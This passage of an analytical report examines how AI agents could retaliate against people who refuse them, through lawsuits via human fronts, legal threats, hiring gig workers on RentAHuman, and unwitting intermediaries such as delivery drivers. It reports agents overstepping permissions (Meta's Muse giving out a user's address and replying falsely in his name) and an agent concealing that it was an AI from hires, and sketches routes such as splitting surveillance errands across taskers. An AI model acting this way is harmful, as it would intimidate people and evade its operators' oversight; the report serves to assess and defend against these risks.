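In February 2026, news spread that an agent from Moltbook had sued a human in Orange County, North Carolina. Kenh14's *Một AI khởi kiện con người ra tòa* reported that the suit sought $100 and accused a human collaborator of not paying the agent for its work and treating it badly. VnExpress' *Moltbook* dated the filing to 1 February. Both said a human had filed the suit as the agent's "next friend", a role that lets an adult sue on behalf of a child or someone who lacks mental capacity.

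Software probably cannot get around its lack of capacity to sue by having a person sue on its behalf as its "next friend". In *Naruto v. Slater* (2018), a case about a monkey's photographs of itself, a federal appeals court held that nobody could sue as an animal's next friend. That ruling did not bind North Carolina's courts, but software seems unlikely to do better there.

Neither the representative's name nor any ruling appears to be public. Kenh14 called the outcome unclear, and VnExpress relayed a prediction that the suit would fail. Artificial Lawyer's *Moltbook* (2026) called the suit a stunt because an agent is not a legal person.

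The betting site Polymarket had given people a financial reason to file by letting them bet on whether a Moltbook agent would sue a human by the end of February. Under the rules, which Struct reproduces, any filing that named the agent as plaintiff counted, even if a court later threw it out. Trading reached $663,000, and in the last trades shown, "Yes" sold for 99.9 cents on the dollar, so traders evidently thought a payout was almost certain. Someone holding a "Yes" bet could have profited by filing a $100 claim. Nobody has shown that the filer did, but the market makes it more plausible that the filing was a stunt.

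Agents on Moltbook also posted about lawsuits that may never have existed. The Express Tribune's *Moltbook Mirror* described an agent that claimed to have sued its owner over unpaid overtime. Such posts may be role-play, and they are weak evidence of whether an agent can use a court.

#### Deceived and invented plaintiffs

A person might also sign the papers because an agent has persuaded them that they have a strong claim, or because they don't understand what they are signing. That plaintiff would be real, so the papers would look normal to a clerk. An invented plaintiff is easier to expose, because the defendant's lawyer will try to contact them and a judge may order them to appear. By then, though, the target may have spent weeks responding.

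A company can also sue, but in federal court it needs a lawyer, who could lose their licence and should ask who the client is. None of these plaintiffs gives an agent a right to sue, but a willing one who signs whatever the agent writes comes close, because the agent can then do most of a human litigant's work.

### Lawsuits are cheaper to write

Most people who sue without a lawyer lose, but AI appears to be helping more of them file suits. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) examined about 2.8 million US federal civil cases, excluding prisoners' petitions. The share of plaintiffs without lawyers rose from 11.33% before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to 16.94% afterwards. It had been rising by less than 0.1 percentage points a year and then rose by about three.

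The increase remained after adjusting for the pandemic, the court district and the mix of cases, but its timing does not prove that AI caused it, because something else may have changed after 2022. For more direct evidence, Cohen-Sasson checked complaints about civil rights and various federal statutes for textual features typical of AI writing. Among recent complaints that did not use a court template, 13.9% had these features, after allowing for false positives in older complaints. The complaints with these features cited more law than the others, but courts dismissed 61.1% of them, compared with 53.6% of the others.

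Thubron's *People without lawyers are using AI to flood courts with lawsuits* describes a working paper by Anand Shah and Joshua Levy, who found a similar rise in the share of federal cases without lawyers, to 16.8% in fiscal 2025. Both studies use federal court records, so they are not fully independent. Shah and Levy also found that the number of docket entries these cases created per court in the first 180 days was 158% above the average before AI.

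Thubron describes the case of Donald Sauve of Minnesota, who sued a state judge, his former wife and her lawyer. A court dismissed his first, handwritten complaint in less than a month. Three months later he used ChatGPT and Claude to produce a typed complaint with 50 additional filings. The court dismissed that too, but only after staff had read and recorded every document. People have always sued judges who ruled against them. Judges have broad immunity from such suits, but a volunteer maintainer who had to answer 50 filings would not have that protection.

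Invented citations are another sign of AI use. Bloomberg Government's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* cited a database that recorded 52 rulings on improper AI use in February 2026, up from two in February 2025. Some of the increase may be due to judges getting better at spotting it. A made-up case can discredit the person who cites it, but the other side first has to discover that the case does not exist.

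#### Nippon Life v. OpenAI

On 4 March 2026, Nippon Life Insurance Company of America sued OpenAI in federal court in Chicago, seeking to make it pay for this burden. Pierga (2026) recounts in *GPT, Esquire* that Graciela Dela Torre had settled a disability claim against Nippon in January 2024 and later came to doubt the terms. Her lawyer told her the settlement was final. According to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT-Drafted Legal Filings Could Drown Unprepared Companies*, she then asked ChatGPT whether the lawyer was "gaslighting" her, and ChatGPT proposed ways to challenge the settlement.

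Nippon alleges that Dela Torre dismissed her lawyer and filed papers that ChatGPT had drafted. AI Law Wiki's *Nippon Life Insurance Sues OpenAI for Practicing Law Without a License* (2026) reports a new complaint and 44 further filings after a judge refused to reopen the case, while Product Law Perspective reports more than 60. Nippon says its defence cost nearly $300,000. It is seeking that amount plus $10 million in punitive damages, according to The Law Reporters' *OpenAI faces US lawsuit alleging ChatGPT practised law without licence*.

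The National Law Review lists three claims in Nippon's suit against OpenAI: interference with a contract, abuse of process and practising law without a licence. OpenAI has called the suit meritless. The case was six weeks old when Pierga wrote about it, and no court appears to have ruled on the claims since, so Nippon's account is still one side of a dispute.

*Designed to Cross*, a commentary from Stanford Law School, argues that accuracy is irrelevant because OpenAI built a system that does not refuse to give legal advice. A developer that lost a lawsuit on that theory would have a strong reason to make its models refuse. But refusals would also affect people with good claims who cannot afford a lawyer, and would do little to stop an operator running an open-weight model.

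Dela Torre was a human with her own grievance, and nothing suggests that ChatGPT was retaliating against Nippon. The suit is relevant to retaliation because of its $300,000 cost, which an insurer can afford but a volunteer could not. Few suits cost nearly that much, but this one reportedly did even though its central claim had already been settled.

### Protection against abusive lawsuits

People sometimes sue critics or journalists to wear them down rather than to win. Lawyers call such a case a SLAPP, short for strategic lawsuit against public participation. Most US states have anti-SLAPP laws, which let a defendant ask for early dismissal. The plaintiff must then usually show that the claim has some merit, and pay the defendant's legal costs if it has none. The European Union adopted a directive in 2024 with similar protections for cross-border cases.

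Anti-SLAPP laws protect speech on public matters, so they may cover a maintainer who explains a refusal in public but not one who closes a request without comment. Some federal appeals courts also refuse to apply certain states' versions. Above all, the defendant still needs somebody to write the motion, and an order for costs will recover little from a front with no savings and nothing from an invented plaintiff.

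Judges can also punish a plaintiff for filing in bad faith. Under Rule 11, a defendant who wants a penalty normally has to give the plaintiff 21 days to withdraw the filing first, so a harasser can often avoid the penalty by withdrawing it. Bloomberg Government reported that at least 24 people without lawyers had faced financial penalties in the AI cases, a small number given how many such filings courts now receive.

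A court can require persistent litigants to get permission before filing each new suit. In California, it can impose such an order on a person who has lost five cases in seven years without a lawyer, not counting small claims. Judge Patrick Schiltz went further with Sauve and ordered staff to shred any more papers he sent.

All of these measures apply to a named person. Sauve cannot easily take on another identity, but an agent that has lost under one plaintiff's name can look for another plaintiff. Cohen-Sasson found that complaints with signs of AI drafting were substantially more likely than others to come from apparent first-time filers, whom orders against repeat litigants do not cover.

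A penalty can still deter a person acting as a front who understands the risk, and forging a signature on a court paper may be a crime. It does not deter software, which has no savings or record to protect. It may not deter the operator either, unless the defendant can prove who that is. The defendant might have to use the lawsuit to find out, for instance by asking the judge to order the plaintiff to explain who wrote the papers. A real plaintiff facing that order has good reason to identify the operator.

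### Threats that never reach a court

A legal threat avoids most of these obstacles. It needs no filing fee or process server, and it can frighten the recipient even if the sender never intended to sue. The fear is reasonable, because someone who has never been sued cannot easily judge whether a claim is serious, and asking a lawyer may cost a few hundred dollars.

Suppose a maintainer expects that defending a lawsuit would cost $20,000 and sees a 5% chance that the sender will file one. The expected cost is $1,000, so approving a small code change seems better than taking the risk. If the maintainer learns that the sender is software and that there is no plaintiff, the chance might fall to 0.1% and the expected cost to $20. As with other hostile messages, much of a legal threat's effect depends on the recipient not knowing who sent it.

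People can often safely ignore an unsigned letter full of mistakes. A serious demand usually comes from an identifiable person or a lawyer whose licence the recipient can look up, and it describes a loss that a court could remedy. Large organisations receive many empty threats and have staff to sort through them.

Some organisations wait for a real filing before they respond, so a letter that only threatens legal action means little to them. Engadget described a Facebook page owner named Bouzad who heard from Meta's law firm about three weeks after he filed a claim. He said Meta's representatives later told him they would not help with his other pages unless they were part of a lawsuit, so he filed six more small claims.

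But a volunteer has no legal department, and AI has made mistakes harder for a layperson to notice. Sauve's second complaint was as baseless as his first but looked much more professional. Many recipients would not know how to check whether a cited case exists. So legal threats from agents are likely to work mainly on individuals without legal advice, particularly when the letter names a real person who could plausibly sue. Even a recipient who ignores the letter may be more cautious about refusing the next request, which is the effect the *Burlington* test measures.

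### How far an agent can get in court

An agent can send a legal threat without human help. Baby Mia apparently sent one, and if Thomas's account is accurate, it may also have filed a lawsuit with little involvement from him. But no agent is known to have sued an individual gatekeeper over a refusal, and an agent could not lawfully do so without a human or a company as plaintiff.

A court is more likely to act than an employer or a regulator. It will usually open a case for anyone who files the right papers and pays the fee, and the defendant then has to respond. Winning is harder, since judges dismiss most complaints that look AI-written. The main danger for a target is the burden of responding, followed by a default judgment if they do not take the papers seriously.

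An agent can draft a federal lawsuit in minutes, but the filing fee alone makes it more expensive than a letter or an out-of-court complaint. A retaliator who wanted to file hundreds of lawsuits would have to pay the fee or submit a sworn waiver request for each one. Small claims cases are cheaper, but their early hearings make it hard to pursue many at once.

Legal action depends on human plaintiffs, signatures and witnesses more than any of the earlier channels do. An angry person can sue, sign and testify themselves, but an agent has to borrow or fake a plaintiff, signature or witness, and each one creates a record that may lead back to its operator. If the operator or someone else is willing to sign, the agent can do nearly everything else except deliver the papers and give evidence.

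## Hiring people through online marketplaces

An agent can try to pay someone to do what it physically cannot, such as carry court papers to a door or appear at a hearing. Many people already do short jobs for strangers through gig platforms such as Taskrabbit. These workers, called taskers, often do not know a job's purpose. If agents can hire taskers reliably, their lack of a body is much less of an obstacle to retaliation.

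RentAHuman is a marketplace built for AI agents to hire people. The software engineer Alexander Liteplo made it in a day and a half and launched it with his co-founder, Patricia Tani, on 1 February 2026 (Becher, 2026, *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*). Some of the first tasks were plainly publicity. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* described an offer of $100 to stand in a crowded place with a sign saying that an AI had paid for it. Others were ordinary errands, such as collecting a parcel from a post office.

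### From posting a task to paying for it

Software can read profiles and hire people on a gig platform through an application programming interface (API), the part of a service that other programs can use directly. RentAHuman has an API and supports the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting language models to outside tools. The operator has to make the connection once, and the agent can then use the marketplace by itself.

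Going by Becher's description, an agent checking whether a shop is open would search RentAHuman's directory by location and hourly rate. It can message one person directly or post a task, which the site calls a bounty, with instructions and a price. People apply for the bounty, and the agent picks one. RentAHuman holds the payment in escrow while the tasker goes to the shop and sends back proof, usually a photograph with the time or location attached. Once the agent accepts the proof, the platform releases the money through a cryptocurrency wallet, the payment company Stripe or credit on the site.

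None of these steps requires the operator's approval. However, Heise's *Rent a human* pointed out that humans also write some of the requests, so a task on the site may not involve an agent.

Ordinary gig platforms work in much the same way. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) describes how workers on Upwork, Fiverr and Taskrabbit compete through bids or standard listings, and how customers choose among them by reviews and reputation. Krook (2026) argues in *The AI Criminal Mastermind* that an agent could also hire through Upwork or Fiverr once its user has supplied card details or a login. Those sites are slightly more awkward for software because they expect a human customer. Specialist services are also appearing. The start-up investor Y Combinator lists Humwork, which lets an agent that gets stuck consult a human expert, such as a lawyer. Closing RentAHuman would therefore not stop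 agents from hiring people.

### Profiles and completed jobs

In December 2026, RentAHuman claimed more than 787,000 profiles listing over 100 countries. A profile shows only that somebody signed up. The site had claimed about 590,000 by March, according to Becher, and 776,000 by July, according to JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026), so sign-ups have slowed sharply.

The home page gives no figure for completed jobs. The latest comes from Tani, who put it at more than 5,500 in March, or about one for every 107 people registered at the time. Nobody outside the company has verified it. Among early reports, Landes's *Rent-a-Human* said the site claimed more than 70,000 people, but researchers could find only 83 visible profiles. A $40 job to collect a parcel had attracted 30 applicants, but nobody had done it. Financial Express' *Beyond the bot* reported that more than 160,000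 people had signed up but only 81 agents were posting jobs.

So the site has had far more workers than work, and a retaliator, who needs only one person, could easily find someone available. But that person must be near the target. If 787,000 profiles were spread evenly over the world's population, a town of 20,000 people would have about two. Real profiles presumably cluster in large cities, where an agent would have plenty of choice.

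### What customers asked for in February 2026

The most detailed evidence comes from *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, by two independent researchers, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026). On 20 February they downloaded all 303 publicly visible tasks, which dated back to 5 February. According to the site's records, customers had posted 204 tasks through the website, 52 through the API and 47 through MCP. The researchers call the API and MCP programmatic channels, and together these accounted for 99 tasks (32.7%).

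Half of the tasks paid $25 or less per worker, and more than a third paid under $10. Only 14 of the 303 tasks (4.6%) required a worker to be physically present somewhere. Mehta and Deshkumar give this as 8.3%, which is the share of the 168 tasks that were still open. Workers could do most of the rest from home, so the marketplace involved less in-person work than its slogans suggested.

The two researchers separately judged whether each task was a security concern, agreed closely, and sorted the suspicious ones into six classes.

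| Class of abuse | Tasks | Median pay | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance and fact-checking | 12 | $10 | Phoning a public library to confirm its opening hours |
| Account fraud | 8 | $13 | Opening email accounts for somebody else in bulk |
| Social media manipulation | 5 | $1 | Following an account |
| Referral fraud | 5 | $4 | Joining a cryptocurrency exchange through a referral link |
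| Impersonation | 4 | $60 an hour | Attending job interviews as another person |
| Help with login codes | 1 | $60 | Assisting with a one-time password |

Most of this abuse is fraud, and none of the classes covers threats or violence. The abuse also isn't unique to agents. Mehta and Deshkumar cite earlier studies that found abuse in about 30% of jobs on Freelancer.com, an ordinary freelance marketplace.

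#### Who posted the tasks

Tasks that arrive through an API do not necessarily come from autonomous agents. Anyone can obtain an API key and use it in a short program, and a person may be approving each step of what an agent does through MCP. Mehta and Deshkumar acknowledge this and offer further signs of automation. One MCP account posted 20 tasks, typically 28 seconds apart. Other accounts reused near-identical wording, and some told workers to send results to a web address that leads only to the poster's own computer.

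These signs are convincing evidence that software submitted the tasks, but they don't show who decided what to ask for. A person with a list of errands and a script would leave the same traces. The researchers call 32.7% a lower bound because a bot that operates a web browser would look like a human customer. That is correct for automated posting, but the share of tasks posted by agents acting on their own initiative could be higher or lower.

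Taskers had even less information about who had posted a task. The platform labelled the poster as human on 300 of the 303 tasks, including all 99 from programmatic channels, so a tasker who refused to work for a machine could not have relied on that label.

#### The person in San Francisco

One task asked workers to find a named individual in San Francisco and make contact in person, which is the closest any task in the sample comes to sending someone to a target's home. The task listed skill in open-source intelligence (OSINT), which means gathering information from public sources.

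Mehta and Deshkumar do not report who posted the task, through which channel, or whether anyone accepted it. Its purpose may have been harmless, such as a surprise or a sales pitch to an investor. Still, a customer was able to publish a request to track down a private person, and the request was still on the site when the researchers collected their data.

#### The Pepsi in Barcelona

They also describe a task from an MCP agent called Clawdia to deliver a specific item to a specific person in Barcelona at an exact time, with no apparent human review. They class it as a security concern and present it as a complete route from software to the physical world, but their account probably makes the task look worse than it was.

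Krook quotes a request for somebody to meet "my human David" with a cold Pepsi at the door of a private members' club at 19:30 on 13 February. This is almost certainly the request excerpted in Mehta and Deshkumar's appendix, where the drink and the venue are blanked out, because the city, time and phrasing match.

In the full version, the recipient is David, the agent's own operator. He presumably knew about the delivery, since the plan depended on him standing outside the club at half past seven. This was most likely a joke or a demonstration. It still shows an agent's account requesting a timed delivery to a person, though neither source reports whether the Pepsi arrived.

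#### Figures that disagree

Several of the paper's totals conflict, most importantly those on whether people carried out the tasks. The 303 tasks had places for 12,049 workers, because a single social media campaign might want 500. Mehta and Deshkumar count 295 filled places, or 2.4%, but their table of how views turned into applications and hires gives 0.8%. Elsewhere they say that 97.4% of tasks were wholly or partly filled, which they calculated by dividing the 295 filled places by the 303 tasks.

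The text lists 50,953 applications, but the table lists 29,953. The lower figure is more likely to be right because it equals the sum of the table's rows. The six classes of abuse add up to 35 tasks, but the researchers say their screening rules caught 51 cases of abuse. They do not explain the other 16.

This doesn't change the broad picture, because people filled very few places on either count. But nobody appears to have repeated the measurement, so the best available figures still come from the site's first three weeks and contain errors.

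### People who tried the work

Reporters who signed up as taskers found little work. The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* summarised the two days that WIRED reporter Reece Rogers spent on RentAHuman. He cut his rate to $5 an hour, and no agent contacted him. He applied to listen to a podcast and post about it for $10, but got no reply. He earned nothing, according to the headline of his own account, which Ars Technica reprinted as *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026).

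An agent called Adi offered Rogers $110 to take flowers and marketing material to Anthropic on behalf of an AI start-up. When he hesitated, it sent him ten messages in 24 hours and then emailed him. Becher says that human founders closely managed some of the supposedly autonomous agents Rogers encountered, using them to promote their companies.

In the February study, one of the two researchers also tried a task. He followed an Instagram page and sent a screenshot as proof, but the customer never accepted his application or paid him. Mehta and Deshkumar suspect that customers systematically take work submitted with applications and then close the task. They point out that 35 of the 37 tasks marked as completed had no filled places, but customers may also have closed tasks for which nobody had done any work.

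Artificial Studio (2026), a company blog, retold a sceptical investigation by the German newspaper Die Zeit and concluded that the excited claims about agents managing human workers at scale were untrue.

There is some evidence that people do complete paid work through RentAHuman. Qazinform's *AI now hires humans for physical world tasks* reproduced a post of 5 February in which a user wrote "I got paid". In Y Combinator's *RentAHuman*, the company says it has handled in-store photographs, supply runs and household chores that people recorded to train robots, and is running an experiment with an AI-managed laundromat. These claims come from a three-person company promoting its own service, but they are not implausible. People probably now complete some real work through the site, much of it for companies that collect data, but an agent with a one-off errand may still have to wait for someone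 who turns up.

This would be less of a problem for a retaliator than for an honest customer who needs a parcel collected, because someone who wants to frighten a target can repost the errand until it works. Adi's behaviour towards Rogers suggests that agents will keep asking.

### Agents with staff

An agent with employees does not have to depend on strangers from a marketplace. Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests agents by giving them real businesses, has set up several such agents. In April 2026 it opened a shop in the city managed by Luna, an agent based on Anthropic's Claude. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reported that the founders gave Luna $100,000 and a company credit card.

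Luna advertised on the job site Indeed, held interviews and hired two people. According to SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026), it did not initially tell them that they would be working for an AI. bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект* recounts, citing Bloomberg, that when a candidate remarked that the interviewer's camera was off, Luna replied that it was an AI and had no face. Luna also found painters through the review site Yelp, instructed them by phone, paid them and left a review. Luna's case is better evidence that an agent can hire people for physical work than anything in the RentAHuman sample, because the work was completed and the press could visit the result.

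Andon Labs has also put AI agents in charge of cafés. Fortune (2026) reported that the agent running one café advertised for a barista, sifted the applications, interviewed candidates by phone and made offers without human help. At the company's Stockholm café, an agent called Mona often messages staff outside working hours, according to the Associated Press's *The barista is human* (2026).

In August, Luna fired an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that Luna acted only after a reminder of the attendance policy it had written. The staff handbook had dropped out of Luna's working memory, according to Employment Practices Solutions' *What Happens When AI is in Charge?* (2026), which cites Time. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, dismissed the whole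 shop as marketing for Andon Labs and acknowledged that his own article added to the publicity.

The dismissal is an exception to the claim that an agent has no job and so cannot fire anyone. But Luna had insider power only because Andon Labs, the legal employer, granted it. The company's staff deal with personnel matters, and it has said in a statement reproduced by SFist that nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgement alone. Persistent lateness is also an ordinary reason to dismiss someone, and none of the reports suggests that Luna was retaliating.

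An agent in Luna's position has power over its own staff but not over a software maintainer or a journal editor. To retaliate against someone like that, it could send its employees on errands. An employee who takes instructions from an agent every day might deliver an envelope for it without asking why, whereas a stranger who receives the same request from an unknown account has more reason to question it. But an employee would be easier to trace and could complain to a human at the company.

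Luna may be unreliable. OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an incident summary that AI software generated for a monitoring site, lists an attempt by Luna to hire someone in Afghanistan for a shop in San Francisco.

### Errands that could serve retaliation

Nobody has reported an agent hiring a person to retaliate against a gatekeeper, but customers have posted tasks that closely resemble several of the errands this would require.

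| Possible errand | Closest recorded request | Did anyone carry it out? |
|---|---|---|
| Photographing a target's house | Photographs of a glacier with the location attached | Unknown, though RentAHuman says it has supplied photographs of shops |
| Delivering a note | Flowers and marketing material for Anthropic | Unknown; Rogers hesitated |
| Approaching the target | The named person in San Francisco | Unknown |
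| Attending a meeting under a pretext | Impersonating an engineer in interviews and daily team meetings | Unknown |
| Posing as a complainant | None | Not applicable |

Photographing a house is the easiest of these tasks to imagine. A tasker might assume the request came from an estate agent, and in many places anybody may photograph a building from the street. The AI agent would learn little from a new picture because old ones of most streets are already online. But a picture taken that morning would alarm the owner because it would prove that somebody had been outside.

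Florists, couriers and restaurants deliver to any address for anyone who pays, so delivering a note does not require a gig platform. In 2025, unknown people sent unsolicited pizzas to the homes of US federal judges, some in the name of Judge Esther Salas's murdered son. The drivers were doing their normal jobs, but the judges understood that somebody knew where they lived. An agent with a payment account could probably place such an order, and this seems a more likely way to reach a target's home than a marketplace where $40 jobs go undone.

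Attending a meeting demands more of the tasker. Krook lists in-person meetings among the jobs on RentAHuman, and a hired person could go to a public event where the target is speaking. Visiting the target's workplace with an invented story is harder, because colleagues will ask questions that the tasker cannot answer. Customers have looked for people willing to keep up a pretence for weeks, as in the impersonation tasks. But those tasks paid $60 an hour, far above the site's median, and the customers were seeking a salary, which a retaliator would not gain.

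The largest gap in the earlier channels is that regulators, employers and courts can all expose an invented accuser by asking for a meeting. A hired tasker could attend that meeting, though no such request appears in Mehta and Deshkumar's classes. Some people already complain for money. Entrepreneur's *This Company Will Hire a 'Karen' to Complain For You*, whose title uses the slang word for a demanding complainer, described a firm that typically charges $50 to $75 to make calls and write letters for dissatisfied customers. RentAHuman's home page now links to a site labelled "Karens for hire". But a false witness would have to go further than a representative who speaks openly for a customer, by lying about personal experience and perhaps swearing to it. Most taskers would see that $25 is too little for risking a perjury charge.

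An agent could also divide up a job so that no tasker recognises its purpose. JURIST's commentary, by an Iranian lawyer who had tried to register as a worker, describes a hypothetical agent that hires several people to each note one small fact about the same person's day. Only the agent would know that together they were following that person. The commentary gives no real case of this, and the low completion rates suggest that some of the observations would be missing. The commentary also raises the question of who would be liable.

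#### One willing person is enough

The reluctance of most taskers offers limited protection, because only one has to agree to a retaliatory errand. The median task in the February sample drew 29 applications. If each of 29 applicants had a 2% chance of going through with the errand despite finding it odd, and they decided independently, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.98²⁹, or about 44%. With a 10% chance each, it would be about 95%.

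Both percentages are invented, and the median may be too high for this purpose, since most of the tasks could be done from anywhere and an errand at a particular house would draw fewer applicants. The calculation also assumes that the agent can tell a willing applicant from one who will take the job and not show up, or can try again after each failure. It illustrates that a customer selects from whoever applies. An employer who receives a malicious letter may well use good judgement, but an agent looking for a tasker can pass over every applicant who does.

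### Screening tasks before people see them

A marketplace can review a task before publishing it, so it has a much better chance of stopping retaliation than an email provider does. But Mehta and Deshkumar found no sign of moderation in February, and requests for 100 accounts with shared passwords stayed up for their full term.

To test how hard screening would be, the researchers wrote seven simple rules to detect signs of abuse such as account-creation wording, requests to move the conversation elsewhere, and very cheap tasks with many openings. The rules flagged 52 of the 303 tasks. The researchers judged 51 of those to be abusive and one to be a false positive.

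That result is too good to expect in practice. The researchers labelled the tasks before writing the rules, which they say prevents circular reasoning, but they wrote the rules knowing what the abusive tasks looked like and tested them on the same tasks. They also re-examined two borderline cases that the rules had caught, decided both were abusive, and did not count obvious spam as a false positive. A fair test would use tasks the researchers had not seen when they wrote the rules. They accept that a careful customer could evade the rules by rewording or rearranging a request, and they call the rules a minimum rather than a full defence.

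A more basic problem for detecting retaliation is that none of the seven rules concerns errands aimed at an individual. One rule, for low-paid tasks open to many workers, accounted for 35 of the flags. A request for one person to photograph one house is not suspicious in itself. To catch it, a platform would have to ask why the customer wants the picture or notice that several tasks concern the same address.

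Mechanical Turk, Amazon's long-established marketplace for small online jobs, has a clear *Acceptable Use Policy* that forbids illegal, harmful and fraudulent uses and makes customers and workers responsible for any automated tool they run. The policy gives Amazon grounds to close an account, but Amazon must detect violations by other means. The figure for Freelancer.com suggests how much abuse can remain on an established platform. In December, RentAHuman advised customers on its home page to check a worker's verification before hiring. Workers have at least as much need to know about the customer. Mehta and Deshkumar recommend telling workers whether a task came from software and requiring a human to approve risky tasks.

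RentAHuman screens people by country. When JURIST's commentator registered from Iran, the site immediately told him that bounties were not available in that country. The site can evidently block things automatically when it has a strong reason to, such as sanctions law.

### The same four questions for hired help

An agent can post a task, choose an applicant and pay them without its operator's involvement. Luna's hiring of painters is the strongest evidence of this, because agents can't be distinguished from people using scripts in the February data. No one has tested whether an agent with its usual safeguards would knowingly post a task as retaliation.

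The people an AI agent hires have no authority over the target, but they don't need any because a visit or delivery affects the target directly. They do have to turn up, and people hired through RentAHuman often have not. Delivery firms are more dependable, but they will only do their usual work.

Money is a small obstacle. A $25 errand costs less than the $405 filing fee for a federal lawsuit. A human retaliator would pay about the same for the errand, or could drive over and do it for free. The agent's advantage over that person is that it can send someone to a house on another continent without its operator appearing on a doorbell camera.

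In return, hiring someone makes the agent depend on more people and records than writing a letter does. The agent needs a funded account with the platform or shop, which keeps the messages and payment details. The tasker can also tell the police what the instructions were. An angry neighbour who delivers a threat in person avoids creating that witness, but has to be willing to go to the recipient's door.

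## Intermediaries who do not know whom they serve

A witness who saw nothing wrong is less of a risk to a retaliator. A pizza driver who delivers an order to the right address has done an ordinary job and can tell the police little beyond what was on the ticket. The person who opens the door may still be frightened, because they ordered nothing, never published their address and recently made an unpopular decision.

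An intermediary therefore does not have to share the retaliator's purpose, or even know it exists. A buyer who comes to collect something the target never offered for sale can have the same effect as the driver, as can a caller confirming an appointment that nobody made.

### A buyer outside Matt Robb's building

In September 2026 an AI agent brought a stranger to its user's home by mistake. Matt Robb, who reviews consumer technology in Toronto, was experimenting with letting Meta's new assistant, Muse, manage his Facebook Marketplace listings. Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026), which relays reporting by the Guardian, says that a buyer named Usman asked whether a keyboard was still available. Muse answered immediately, agreed on a price and sent him Robb's address.

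Usman arrived at Robb's apartment building several hours later with his wife and daughter. He had driven for 30 minutes, according to TechRadar's *‘You gotta never do that again’*. When he texted that he was there, Muse replied "Yep I'm here!", although Robb was out and knew nothing about the sale. Usman gave up after 20 minutes. An hour later Muse apologised in Robb's name for having been "tied up". Usman believed throughout that he was writing to Robb.

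Robb had entered his address as the pickup location. The Los Angeles Times' *He let Meta’s AI agent sell a keyboard* traced the disclosure to an "always allow" permission he had granted when connecting Muse to his Marketplace profile. He had assumed the agent would still check with him before accepting an offer or giving out the address.

The Free Press Journal's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Acts On Its Own* reports that Meta had said Muse asks for confirmation before sensitive actions. Meta also warns users that Muse can "make mistakes or take unexpected actions". The company had not commented on the case by 28 September, but it later contacted Robb to discuss what had gone wrong. When the Associated Press asked about a separate mistake, in which Muse had apparently suggested that Robb would accept $100 less than his minimum price for another item, Meta acknowledged the error but did not comment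 further.

This was a mistake, and Muse had no dispute with Robb. Yet an annoyed stranger stood outside Robb's home at night and had been told that Robb was in, which is much like what a retaliator might want. The agent did not have to pay or persuade the stranger, because he wanted a keyboard. Robb was relieved that his building had security and told the Associated Press that the outcome could have been far worse for someone more vulnerable.

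A hostile agent would have to find the target's address and advertise from its own account, whereas Robb had given Muse his address, his account and a real keyboard to sell. People have used false adverts to send strangers to someone's home for years. The Muse case shows that an agent can handle the whole conversation that brings the visitor to the door, including a false reply on arrival, without anyone but the visitor reading the messages.

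### Pizza deliveries to judges

Nobody has suggested that AI agents ordered the unsolicited pizzas delivered to US judges' homes in 2025, but those deliveries are the best evidence of what a campaign can achieve through people doing their ordinary jobs.

Judge Esther Salas said the US Marshals, who protect federal judges, had told her of more than 100 pizza deliveries to judges and their families since 2024, most of them in 2025, according to *Judges who rule against Trump are getting 'pizza doxings'* (Riccardi, 2025). Other judges thought the total might be in the hundreds, across at least seven states, Hawkins reported for the Washington Post. IBTimes UK put the number of judges affected at more than 50, based on judges' testimony. About two dozen orders named the recipient as Daniel Anderl, Salas's murdered son, according to CBS News.

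In Scottish Legal News' *US*, Salas described an escalation in which pizzas went first to judges, then to their children, and then to both in the name of her son, Anderl. His name conveyed the threat because the man who killed him in 2020 had posed as a deliveryman. Most drivers would not have known that when they read the ticket.

Judge Robert Lasnik received one after a television station in his region picked up an article quoting his criticism of attacks on judges. His two adult children, who live in different cities, also received them. Lasnik told Riccardi that he took the message to mean "we know where you live, we know where your kids live", and that they could end up dead like Anderl.

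Many of the judges were hearing lawsuits against the Trump administration, and Office of Senator Whitehouse (2025) listed the deliveries among the forms of intimidation aimed at judges who had ruled against the administration. Retaliation is therefore the most likely motive for many of the orders, although nobody can confirm this until investigators identify the senders. In a letter published by the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025), Senator Richard Durbin called the deliveries threats and asked the Justice Department how many suspects it had identified and how many people it had prosecuted.

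In March 2026 the director of the Marshals Service told The Washington Times (2026) that the investigation was still open, that the FBI and the CIA were helping, and that he was satisfied with its progress. No arrest appears to have been made public. At $25 each, a hundred orders would have cost $2,500. The orders drew in several federal agencies for more than a year.

These deliveries would easily pass the *Burlington* test. Judges can withstand more than most gatekeepers because marshals protect them, and Riccardi reported that more than 60 who had ruled against Trump were getting extra help removing their personal details from websites. A volunteer moderator who received the same pizza deliveries would have to persuade local police that they were a threat.

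Police can also be unwitting intermediaries. After Judge John Coughenour halted an executive order on birthright citizenship in January 2025, police sent an armed team to his home in response to a false report of an attack.

### Saboteurs recruited through messaging apps

Remote organisers have also persuaded strangers to commit serious crimes. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, European governments have accused Russian intelligence services and their proxies of using Telegram and similar apps to recruit people for arson and sabotage. Russia denies this. Recruits are often young and short of money, and handlers may start them on minor jobs such as spraying graffiti or photographing a site.

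In March 2024 a group of men set fire to an east London warehouse that held supplies for Ukraine. Dylan Earl, a small-time drug dealer, had contacted an account linked to the Russian mercenary group Wagner over Telegram. He organised the attack with another man but did not go to the warehouse. In October 2025 a court sentenced Earl to 17 years in prison and five other men to between seven and 12 years.

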